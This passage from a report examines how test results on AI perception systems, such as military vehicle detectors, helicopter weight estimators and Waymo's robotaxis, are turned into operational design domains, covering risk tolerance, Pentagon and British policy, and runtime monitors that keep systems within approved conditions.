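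Altered images are useful only if a model responds to them roughly as it does to real bad weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for models that interpret street scenes. Average performance on artificially degraded images correlated strongly with average performance in real bad conditions. This is good evidence for using altered images to choose between models, but weaker evidence for using them to set an ODD, which depends on the error rate itself. If three models scored 80%, 70% and 60% on artificial snow and 50%, 40% and 30% on real snow, the correlation would be perfect, but every artificial score would be 30 points too high.

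*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, adjusts its artificial rain and snow until selected features of their appearance fall within the range found in real photographs. According to its documentation, this does not show whether results carry over to real weather. *CrowdCC* also found that the tested models ranked in almost the same order under lens flare and haze, with a correlation of 0.944, but kept both effects because similar scores can have different causes.

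Altered images are thus better for finding conditions where the model is weak than for approving conditions. If performance falls steeply between two strengths of simulated haze, the testers know to fly on real days with haze in that range. Because 300 hazy versions of one photograph show the same few vehicles, they are no more independent than 300 frames of video.

### Interpolating between tested points

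Nobody can test every camera angle or amount of haze, so any map of a continuous condition relies partly on interpolation, which means estimating performance between two tested points from the results at each. Suppose the detector finds 90% of vehicles when the camera looks down at 20° from the horizontal and 86% at 40°. A straight line between these results gives an estimate of 88% at 30°.

This estimate is justified only if performance can't change abruptly between the two points. If engineers knew that the detection rate never changed by more than one percentage point per degree, the result at 20° would guarantee a detection rate of at least 80% at 30°. Engineers rarely have such a limit for a learned model, and without one the two results are compatible with any detection rate at 30°.

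The Pentagon's Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment argues in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that testers can cover a system with a very large number of possible states only if they can describe its performance envelope well enough to interpolate within the tested region and extrapolate beyond it. The office says this is difficult because there is no theory of machine learning and because small changes in the input often produce chaotic changes in the output.

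Testers can sometimes discover regularities in performance by experiment. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) examined how radar recognition depends on the depression angle. The researchers trained networks on 14 different sets of angles, keeping the total amount of data fixed, and tested them on every angle they had left out. They repeated the training three times with different random starting points. Accuracy depended on the distance to the nearest training angle and not on the number of angles in the training set. For radar angles, interpolation is therefore more credible over a small gap than a large one, and a developer with a fixed budget should avoid leaving large gaps. The finding concerns average accuracy, so a network could still fail to recognise a particular vehicle at one angle.

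Testers can check an interpolation by testing the midpoint. If the detector finds 88% of vehicles at 30°, they have some reason to trust the line between 20° and 40°. If it finds only 60%, they need more points. Repeated midpoint tests can also locate the edge of the performance envelope when performance falls steadily, as it did with the artificial haze. Testers can narrow a range of 2.7 to less than 0.1 in five tests by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. This search will miss an isolated weak spot inside the region that seems safe.

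Testers can't interpolate between other conditions. Paving and grass have no midpoint, unlike 20° and 40°, so testers have to try each type of ground cover separately. Camouflage is harder still, because people keep inventing new kinds.

### Reported recognition rates, 2017 to 2026

The Air Force trial that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021 shows the risk of assuming that a score for one condition holds for another. By his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the second set of images differed from the first in viewing angle, number of missiles and sensor. A performance map would have had no score for the new sensor and angle. A well-calibrated model is right nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence, but this program was right about a quarter of the time, which Simpson blamed on the training data.

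He did not say how many missiles the program was tested on. Five right out of 20 would give a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 47%, while 250 out of 1,000 would give 22% to 28%. The trial is good evidence that performance can collapse when conditions change, but the exact rate is uncertain.

Project Maven provides more examples, though most of the figures have reached the public through journalists. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the detections were wrong more than half the time in Somalia, where the project first deployed its algorithms. That is a precision below 50%, a different measure from the recognition rates in later reports.

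The best-known rates come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. York (2024), in *NYT*, an article in the Kyiv Independent, wrote that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven manages closer to 60%, falling to 30% in snow. Military Times described the same data as covering objects in general, with a rate below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Neither account gives the number of images or the share that showed snow. If the 60% is an average that includes snow, Maven's accuracy on the other images depends heavily on that share. It would be 67.5% if a fifth of the images showed snow, and 90% if half did.

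The comparison with soldiers is also incomplete, because both accounts give a single human rate and readers can't tell how far soldiers' accuracy falls in snow. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled early on to judge its algorithms because it had no human baseline. Members of the team also thought the comparison unfair, since an algorithm can search far more territory than a person and pass on what it finds for checking. A model that recognises 60% of the tanks in a huge area may find more tanks than analysts who recognise 84% of those in the small part they have time to examine. A fair comparison needs both rates, the area searched and the number of false alarms.

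Manson describes the same failure in successive new regions. Once the algorithms worked well enough in desert, the team tried them in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different, and accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine, they failed to recognise tanks, could not tell intact tanks from those that had lost their turrets, and could not recognise objects in snow. Scores had fallen to between 10% and 30%, but began to recover after the team collected new satellite images and had the developers retrain the algorithms. New data can therefore extend the map to new conditions, but Manson points out that this takes time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war.

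These rates are out of date because developers have since retrained the models. Newer accounts of Maven suggest progress but don't report performance by condition. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and officials have since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognises a Chinese destroyer. But Manson said in 2026, without giving percentages, that accuracy at sea was still not where anyone would want it, and that a drop of spray on a boat's only camera could interrupt tracking. Camouflage remains a problem on land. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captured less than half of targets because they were camouflaged. His figure is one manufacturer's estimate, not the result of a controlled test.

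In public research on radar images, networks now score about 99% under MSTAR's standard conditions, so this test no longer separates good models from poor ones. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) is a larger and harder dataset, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, recorded at four depression angles and in two radar bands. The vehicles are often off-centre, and some are partly hidden by their surroundings.

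In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, researchers removed the vehicle from each image in this dataset, and a network still identified its type 63.3% of the time. This was far more often than chance, because the background indicated the type. When they tested networks on scenes missing from the training data, removing only the background raised accuracy by eight points. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on large collections of radar images, relied on the background even more than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and it did not solve the problem of new scenes.

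A model that has partly learned to recognise the ground can thus score well on a test set whose scenes match the training data. Testers who map performance should repeat the test with the targets removed, and should keep whole scenes, not just individual images, out of the training data. For the vehicle detector, that would mean flying over places the developers have no pictures of.

### Narrowing the domain of a helicopter weight estimator

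The clearest link between a map and an ODD comes from aviation. Helicopters have no onboard weight sensor, so operators estimate the weight by adding up deliberately cautious figures for the aircraft, crew, fuel and load. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates the weight during take-off from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power. Each input covers 12.5 seconds of flight, with readings every half second. The network was trained on records of Airbus helicopters in service.

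The ODD begins as a range for each of the 14 parameters. Valot and colleagues let engineers make a range narrower than the system's sensors can supply if the data cover some region too thinly or the model performs badly there. Engineers can also exclude a combination of values, such as a low reading of one parameter with a high reading of another. When the parameters fall in an excluded region, the system marks the estimate as invalid.

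The engineers required an average error below 3% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight, and measured 1.9%. They also wanted 99% confidence that the average error over the whole ODD would be within 5% of the measured figure, which here means within about a tenth of a percentage point. If σ is the standard deviation of the individual errors, the number of test samples has to exceed

(2.576σ / (0.05 × average error))²,

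where 2.576 is the value of *z* for 99% confidence. They calculated a minimum of 1,811 samples and had 2,110.

Their published value for σ is 0.05. If that were on the same scale as the 1.9% error, the calculation would require about 18,400 samples, so the two figures are presumably on different scales. A second calculation supports the smaller requirement. The engineers drew 10,000 random resamples from their test results, a technique called bootstrapping, and found with 99% confidence that the average error was below 2%. Both calculations assume that the samples are independent and typical of later flights. If many of the 2,110 take-offs came from the same few helicopters, the real uncertainty would be greater.

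The 1.9% is also an average error over the whole domain. Valot and colleagues state that engineers may remove regions where the model does badly, but they publish no scores by region that would identify one. The error could be much larger for heavily loaded helicopters at high altitude if the test set contained few of them.

There are too few test samples for a full map, because dividing each of the 14 parameters into just three ranges makes 3¹⁴ = 4,782,969 combinations, or more than 2,000 for every sample. Scoring one parameter at a time would need only 42 scores, each from about 700 samples if the data were evenly spread. If the error were 5% in the highest altitude range, the engineers could collect data from more take-offs there and retrain the network, or they could lower the altitude limit and have pilots above it keep using today's cautious figures.

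## How does risk tolerance set the allowed domain?

A model's allowed domain can be set only after someone decides which errors matter for a particular use and how often they may occur. Test data give error rates, but they don't show which rates are acceptable. The helicopter engineers could judge their weight estimator only because they had first decided that its average error must stay below 3% of the maximum take-off weight.

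### The admission rule

A simple rule for turning a performance map into an ODD is to admit a condition if the upper confidence bound on the model's error rate there is below the tolerable rate. Suppose the vehicle detector makes no errors in 300 independent trials on sand, which puts the upper 95% bound at about 1%. The ODD would then include sand for a user who tolerates errors in 2% of cases, but not for one who tolerates them in only 0.1%.

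The rule uses the upper bound on the error rate instead of the measured rate, so it excludes a condition until testing shows that the error rate is within the limit. After 20 error-free trials on grass, the measured rate is 0%, but the upper bound is 14%. For an untested condition, the bound is 100%, so the rule excludes it at any limit below 100%.

Testers should record why they excluded each condition. More trials might justify adding grass to the domain, since the detector has made no errors there yet. But if the detector made 30 errors in 300 trials on snow, its true error rate would almost certainly be above 7%. With a limit of 2%, more tests would be pointless, and the developers would have to retrain the model.

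### Deriving the limit from the cost of mistakes

A user can work out a tolerable rate by comparing the harm from the two possible mistakes. Suppose the detector flags an object, and the operator must act or hold back. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a target, *C*_FP the harm from acting when it is not a target (a false positive), and *C*_FN the harm from holding back when it is (a false negative). Assume that the right decision causes no harm.

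Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*_FP, and holding back has an expected cost of *pC*_FN. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*C*_FP < *pC*_FN, which rearranges to

*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN).

If acting on a wrong flag is as harmful as ignoring a correct one, the operator should act when *p*, the probability that the flag is correct, is above 0.5. If acting on a wrong flag is 99 times as harmful, *p* must be above 0.99, so no more than 1% of flags may be wrong.

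Suppose an army considers three uses for the detector. The first is cueing, which means directing an analyst's attention to a picture. Here a wasted look is a ninth as bad as a missed vehicle, so the threshold is 0.1 and up to 90% of flags are allowed to be wrong. The second use is sending a drone for a closer look, where the two errors are equally bad. The third is supporting a strike, where a false flag is 99 times as bad as a missed vehicle. The table applies the admission rule to invented results from checking 300 flags in each condition.

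| Condition | Wrong flags | Upper 95% bound | Cueing (limit 90%) | Sending a drone (limit 50%) | Supporting a strike (limit 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand, high sun | 0 | 0.99% | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Grass, overcast | 6 | 3.9% | allowed | allowed | excluded |
| Paving, low sun | 60 | 24% | allowed | allowed | excluded |
| Snow, low sun | 180 | 65% | allowed | excluded | excluded |
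| Bare rock | not tested | 100% | excluded | excluded | excluded |

The same model has a wide domain for cueing and a very narrow one for supporting a strike. A single wrong flag on sand would raise the bound for sand to 1.6% and leave the strike domain empty. Each use also needs a separate limit on missed vehicles, because an analyst who opens only the flagged pictures will not see what the detector missed.

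Agreeing on how bad each error is is much harder than agreeing on the algebra, because no common unit covers both a family killed in a car and an enemy truck that escapes to fire on someone else. A commander who chooses 99 to 1 accepts up to one wrong strike in every hundred, and might choose differently if the ratio were explained that way. The harm also varies by target, so using one ratio for all strikes is a simplification. A favourable ratio also cannot make an unlawful attack lawful.

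In this formula, *p* has to come from test results, not from the model's confidence score. The Air Force's missile-recognition program had a confidence of 90% but a measured accuracy of about 25%. If wrongly acting and wrongly holding back were equally harmful, operators who trusted the confidence figure would have acted when they should have held back.

### How common the targets are

Suppose the detector finds 90% of targets and wrongly flags 2% of other objects. In a place where 100 of 10,000 objects are targets, it flags 90 targets and 198 other objects, for a precision of 31%. In a place where 2,000 of 10,000 objects are targets, it flags 1,800 targets and 160 other objects, for a precision of 92%. If acting on a flag requires a precision of at least 50%, an operator should act on flags in the second place but not the first, even if the ground, light and camera are identical.

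The ODD therefore needs a minimum for how common targets are. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *t* the threshold for acting, the share of objects that are targets must be above

*tf* / (*tf* + *d*(1 − *t*)).

For this detector, the minimum share is about 1 object in 400 for cueing, 1 in 46 for sending a drone and 69 in 100 for supporting a strike. An armoured column in empty desert might meet the requirement for a strike, but a town would not. The share can also change without the surroundings visibly changing, for instance when an enemy unit withdraws and residents return. An operator can't judge it from camera images, as they can with snow cover, so someone has to estimate it from other intelligence and keep the estimate up to date.

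Developers could reduce false alarms instead. Where 1 object in 100 is a target, the detector would need a false-alarm rate below about 1 in 10,900 to reach 99% precision. To demonstrate that rate, testers would have to show the detector about 33,000 non-targets without a false alarm.

A second check is usually easier. Each flag multiplies the odds that an object is a target by *d*/*f*, which here is 45. Odds of 1 to 99 become 45 to 99 after one flag, a probability of 31%. A second flag from an independent check of equal quality raises the odds to 2,025 to 99, or 95%, and a third would raise the probability to 99.9%. But a decoy that fools one camera will often fool another, and an analyst looking at the same blurred picture is not fully independent of the model.

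### From a safety target to a model requirement

Civil aviation engineers start from the harm they must prevent and work back to the model. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in 12 successive camera images, and ordinary software confirms a detection if the network found the sign in at least six.

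The derivation has four steps:

1. Engineers rate the severity of a missing or false warning. They rate it as minor, because pilots are also looking for the signs, and aviation guidance allows a minor failure up to once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. They divide that allowance among the parts of the system that could cause the failure. The component containing the network may miss a sign in no more than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.
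3. They calculate how often the network may miss the sign in a single image. The system fails if at least seven of the 12 images are misses. If misses are independent, and each image has a miss probability *m*, the chance of failure is the sum of C(12, *k*)*m*ᵏ(1 − *m*)¹²⁻ᵏ for *k* from 7 to 12, where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 12. This reaches the limit when *m* is about 12.4%, so Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.
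4. They choose a sample size large enough to tell 10% from 12.4%. With a tolerance of 1.2 percentage points and a 0.1% chance of exceeding it, the answer is 26,393 independent images.

A network that misses one sign in ten can thus be part of a system that misses only one in thousands. The tolerable miss rate also depends on the confirmation rule. The network could miss the sign in 17.7% of images if the software required five hits, but in only 8.7% if it required seven. Requiring fewer hits makes false warnings more likely, though. Pai leaves false positives for later work and acknowledges that the present requirements are therefore too optimistic.

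The independence assumption is weak because successive images of one sign, like video frames of one truck, are not separate trials. In the extreme case, where a network misses either every image of a sign or none, a 10% miss rate per image would mean missing one sign in ten, 500 times the allowed rate. Pai accepts that the images are not independent and defends the assumption only as a way to set requirements. Engineers still have to verify the finished component on realistic image sequences. Showing directly that it misses no more than 2 signs in 10,000 would take about 15,000 error-free approaches.

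### Who may accept which risk

Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must follow Military Standard 882E (MIL-STD-882E), the Pentagon's general method for managing safety risks. Engineers using this standard list the hazards of a system and rate each one by the severity of the possible harm and by its probability. The two ratings together give a level of risk:

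| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

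"Catastrophic" includes any death, "critical" includes permanent partial disability, and "marginal" includes an injury that causes at least one lost working day. The numerical probabilities are examples from an appendix, and a programme may define its own.

If a detector's mistake could lead to a strike on a bus, the harm is catastrophic. The risk is then high unless the probability of that mistake is below 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 error-free trials to support. Supporting a probability in the bottom row, below 1 in a million, would take about three million.

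The result also depends on what the engineers count. Suppose one flag in 10,000 leads to a wrongful strike. Counted per flag, the probability is rated remote and the risk serious. If operators act on 10,000 flags in a year, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 63%, so counted per year, the probability is rated frequent and the risk high. A tolerable rate therefore needs a unit, such as errors per flag, per mission or per year.

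The level of risk determines who may accept it. Under long-standing acquisition policy, a programme manager can accept medium and low risks. The programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, decides whether to accept serious risks, and the armed service's top acquisition official decides on high risks. A representative of the system's future users must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, but the people who live near the system's targets have no such representative.

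For software, MIL-STD-882E replaces probability with the degree of control the software has over dangerous equipment, because engineers can seldom estimate how often a program will fail. Software that controls such equipment without a person able to intervene in time needs the most thorough analysis and testing, while software that only informs a person's decision needs less. A detector can therefore move to a stricter category when its role changes, even if the model has not.

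### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, such a weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

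Before approving an autonomous weapon for use, Department of Defense officials must verify that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including likely enemy countermeasures. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Commanders must use weapons in ways consistent with their testing and approval. These rules work much like an ODD. The department does not say how large a difference is substantial, but moving a weapon from desert to snow would probably qualify.

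These officials might never review the vehicle detector. If an operator chooses each target, the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, though it still needs rigorous testing. The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft or software that is not part of a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* considers treating the whole kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

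The directive also doesn't set a tolerable error rate. Its policy is to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. In a commentary for the think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre noted that the 2023 text requires testing and training to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended, whereas the earlier version required them to "ensure" it. He called this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since tests can never guarantee performance, but it leaves open how much confidence is sufficient. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that policy offices and engineers turn such principles into measures that testers can check.

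Outsiders can't tell what levels the reviewers accept in practice. The Pentagon would not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a Pentagon spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo senior review. It also objected that the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on waivers, in a provision AGORA lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* ("Notification of waivers").

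### Faster deployment in 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that gives much more weight to the risks of delay. He instructed the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He told its AI office to arrange with suppliers for the forces to have access to the latest models within 30 days of public release. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid use, along with contracting and hiring rules. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports him saying that the department now treated such barriers as operational risks.

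The strategy also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. As worded, that would include testing rules that exist only in department policy. The under secretary for research and engineering establishes the board and, under Directive 3000.09, also oversees developmental testing and minimum thresholds for risk.

The 30-day rule applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. For a model like the vehicle detector, 30 days would be enough to test each new version on stored labelled images that the developers had not trained on, but not to photograph vehicles in another season.

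President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. He gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered it to review the directive every year. He also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. The memorandum's aims include "rigorous" testing and the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance under varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", so testers would have to go beyond the operational design domain to show that a system is robust.

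Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that the memorandum promises assurance but names no office to provide it and directs no money to it. The White House did name officials to write the standard test methods, so the criticism applies better to the testing itself. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute a one-month deployment rule to the memorandum, but that figure comes from the January strategy. The June memorandum calls only for "rapid onboarding" of advanced models.

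The new directive was due by 3 September 2026. It was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. A reissued directive may since have changed the 2023 rules. Congress could put testing requirements outside the board's control by writing them into law. In July, Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported a step in that direction, though the panel's approval alone did not make the rules law.

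### The British standard

The United Kingdom's policy for military AI is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936; version 1.1, November 2024). An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, summarises the British standard as "appropriate human oversight". The wider British framework calls for "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context. The equivalent American phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

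The British wording emphasises supervision and the American wording emphasises judgement, but both describe the person's role and leave "appropriate" to be settled case by case. Neither would help a commander decide whether an upper bound of 3.9% on wrong flags over grass is too high. NATO's principle, "appropriate levels of judgment and care", is no more precise. Commanders in any of these forces still need a separate numerical limit on errors before they can use test results to define a domain.

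### The costs of narrow and wide domains

A narrow domain can lead to deaths, because people still have to make decisions in the conditions it excludes. If analysts have time to examine only a tenth of the pictures of a snowy region, a detector that finds 60% of the vehicles would greatly help a convoy crossing it, even if the detector is far below the standard for use on its own. This is the best argument for the January strategy's emphasis on speed, because a model can't protect anyone while it is still in testing.

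Commanders should compare a model with whatever they would use in its place. If soldiers misidentify 16% of tanks, a commander who demands an error rate below 0.1% from a model may reject one that would halve the mistakes. The kind of mistake also matters. Different soldiers make different mistakes, whereas a model installed on 500 drones can make the same mistake on all of them in one afternoon.

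A wide domain also creates risks, often for people who had no say in it. An officer who allows use over untested ground accepts a risk on behalf of civilians there and friendly troops whose vehicles are new to the model. US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised the danger to American troops and allies in a letter to Hegseth a week after the June memorandum. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risk if the new directive shortened testing. The questions his office published include how the directive would prevent friendly fire and whether adversaries might deliberately cause accidents so that allies withdraw access to bases and airspace.

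Less testing may not lead to more use. Kane and Chaudhry support removing many old barriers, but they argue that operators learn not to trust a model if nobody has established where it fails, and then work around it. The army then loses the benefit it hoped to gain by moving quickly. Operators may also trust the model too much, especially when it presents its recommendations fluently and with precise coordinates, and act on errors that testing might have found.

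## How is a system kept inside its domain, and how well has that worked?

An order excluding snow from the vehicle detector's ODD has no effect until a person or component notices the snow and withholds the detector's results. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for engineers of automated road vehicles, Hawkins asks developers to show that a vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Good test results on sand are evidence only of the first, because a detector could pass every test there even if its snow monitor never triggered.

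### Rules, monitors and fallbacks

The simplest way to enforce a domain is to restrict where and when people may switch the system on. An army could install the detector only on aircraft at desert bases, or program the software to start only inside an area on a stored map. Such rules are easy to set up and audit, but they depend on what planners know in advance, and snow can start falling after take-off. A crew under pressure may also ignore an order.

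During use, a monitor of measurable conditions continuously compares readings such as position, altitude and camera angle with the limits in the ODD. Most of these monitors apply fixed rules, so engineers can verify and certify them, as Dario and colleagues point out. But each condition needs a sensor, and no instrument on the aircraft measures whether a truck is under netting. Engineers could train a second model to estimate snow cover from the picture, but that model would need its own performance map, and a dirty lens could cause errors in both models at once.

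Detectors of unfamiliar inputs don't need a list of conditions. Engineers measure properties of the training images, such as brightness, and the detector flags any new image whose values were rare or absent in training. It may react to a condition that nobody listed, but only if the condition changes one of the measured properties. In the earlier example of vehicles parked overnight, a thermal picture of cold trucks might look like an ordinary picture of empty ground, so the detector might not flag it.

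Other monitors examine the model's output or the numbers it computes along the way. The simplest kind rejects low-confidence answers. It would have caught few of the errors made by the Air Force's missile-recognition program, which reported high confidence even when it was wrong.

A fallback is what the system does after a monitor triggers. In automated driving, the usual aim is a minimal risk condition, such as a car parked at the roadside. A system can also hand control to a person, but this works only if that person is ready to take over. The fallback is easy when the vehicle detector is directing an analyst's attention, because the software can withhold its results and show the analyst the whole image. It must also display a warning, because otherwise the analyst could not tell withheld results from an image in which the detector found nothing.

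### Forbidden situations and unfamiliar images

Leaving the ODD and receiving an unfamiliar input are different events. The ODD concerns the situation, whereas familiarity depends on how closely the input resembles the training data. For a detector approved to support strikes over sand in high sun, where most objects are military vehicles, all four combinations are possible:

| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
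|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | military trucks on sand at noon | the same trucks in a new paint colour |
| Outside the ODD | sand at noon, after the enemy unit has left and residents have returned | trucks half buried in snow |

The picture taken after the residents return is the most dangerous because it may look entirely normal, even though most of the vehicles the model flags could now be civilian cars. Conversely, an unfamiliar-input detector might reject a picture of newly painted trucks even though the situation is allowed and the model would have found every truck.

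A model can also be wrong about a familiar image in an allowed situation. Dario and colleagues call this an in-distribution error and note that engineers can rarely find its cause. Monitors that examine the model are meant to catch these errors, since the other kinds of monitor have nothing to detect.

### Three monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues compared the three kinds of monitor on the runway-finding task described earlier. Their ODD required clear daylight, good weather, and a fully visible runway with distinctive markings. The aircraft also had to be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone limits six parameters, including distance from the runway (0.08 to 3 nautical miles) and roll (10° either way).

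The team began with 12,212 synthetic training images from a public dataset, and found that only 64% were inside the cone. They discarded the rest and trained a small object-detection network on 6,410 images of 22 runways, keeping another five runways for validation. They then built one monitor of each kind:

- The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and orientation against the cone.
- The unfamiliar-input monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges. It rejected an image if any value was extreme by the standards of the training set.
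- The model monitor recorded the network's internal values when it was right about a training image, and rejected answers whose values fell outside the recorded ranges.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The team counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, drew its box too inaccurately or marked something else. The table gives results per 1,000 images, and its last column is calculated from the others.

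| Monitors | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Model | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| ODD and model | 74 | 127 | 203 | 17.6% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught about half the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another but acknowledge that they reject too many right answers for safety-critical use. The ODD monitor reduced the error rate only to 19.6% (last column), whereas rejecting images at random would leave it at about 20.2%. The network was nearly as accurate on the images this monitor rejected as on the others, so crossing the boundary of the cone was a poor sign of error. Adding the unfamiliar-input monitor to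 the other two caught more errors, but it also rejected so many right answers that the remaining answers were no more reliable.

The unfamiliar-input monitor was more useful when the team degraded the images with fog, noise, excess brightness and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. Fog violates the ODD's weather condition, but the ODD monitor couldn't detect it because the dataset doesn't record weather. In the heaviest fog, the network got 29% of the images wrong, and the unfamiliar-input monitor rejected nearly all of these errors. But it also rejected 95% of all the foggy images, including most of those the network got right. It rejected every image with moderate out-of-focus blur, so it let no errors through at that setting.

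The monitor also missed some serious problems. A moderate blur resembling frosted glass raised the error rate to 39%, but the monitor still rejected only 19% of the images, the same share as without blur.

These monitors were deliberately simple and were tested on synthetic images, so more sophisticated ones may do better. The results show why the share of errors caught isn't enough to judge a monitor. A tester also needs the share of right answers the monitor rejects and the error rate among the answers it accepts, measured separately for each condition.

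### How California approves Waymo's domain

Automated driving has the longest public record of enforcement. In California, a company that wants to deploy driverless cars must state their ODD in an application to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The largest operator is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its approved domain, set out in Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), takes up about two pages, plus maps:

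- **Roads:** all types that a ride or delivery service can reach, including freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks
- **Speed:** all speed limits
- **Weather:** all rain, fog and other conditions, but no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road
- **Time:** all hours of day and night
- **Area:** the territory on the maps

Apart from limits on territory, snow and ice are almost the only exclusions. Waymo reserves the right to apply tighter limits at certain times, near certain road features or in certain weather, and to change them as it sees fit. It also says a car that encounters conditions outside the current limits should be able to reach a minimal risk condition.

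Waymo has expanded its domain mainly by adding territory. The DMV must approve each expansion before it takes effect. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides, then reviews the company's plan for protecting passengers. The dates below come from the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

| Domain approved by the DMV | Plan approved by the CPUC | Territory |
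|---|---|---|
| by December 2022 | August 2023 | San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County |
| January 2024 | March 2024 | parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula |
| March 2025 | May 2025 | more of the Peninsula, including San José |
| November 2025 | August 2026 | more of northern and southern California |

The last step was by far the largest. It opened the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of southern California down to the Mexican border to Waymo's robotaxis, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. It also allowed Waymo to use a new vehicle, the Ojai.

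The DMV can approve an application only if it is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. Like the Pentagon's "acceptable levels", this standard has no numerical threshold. Waymo says it validates its system in each new area before starting driverless service there.

Waymo also uses less of the domain than it is permitted to. The version the DMV approved in March 2025 already included freeways, but Waymo didn't begin public freeway rides around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix until that November. Police1 reported that the Los Angeles rollout would be gradual. Much of the practical enforcement therefore comes from limits Waymo sets itself within a very broad permit.

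### Crash rates to June 2026

By Waymo's own count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower.

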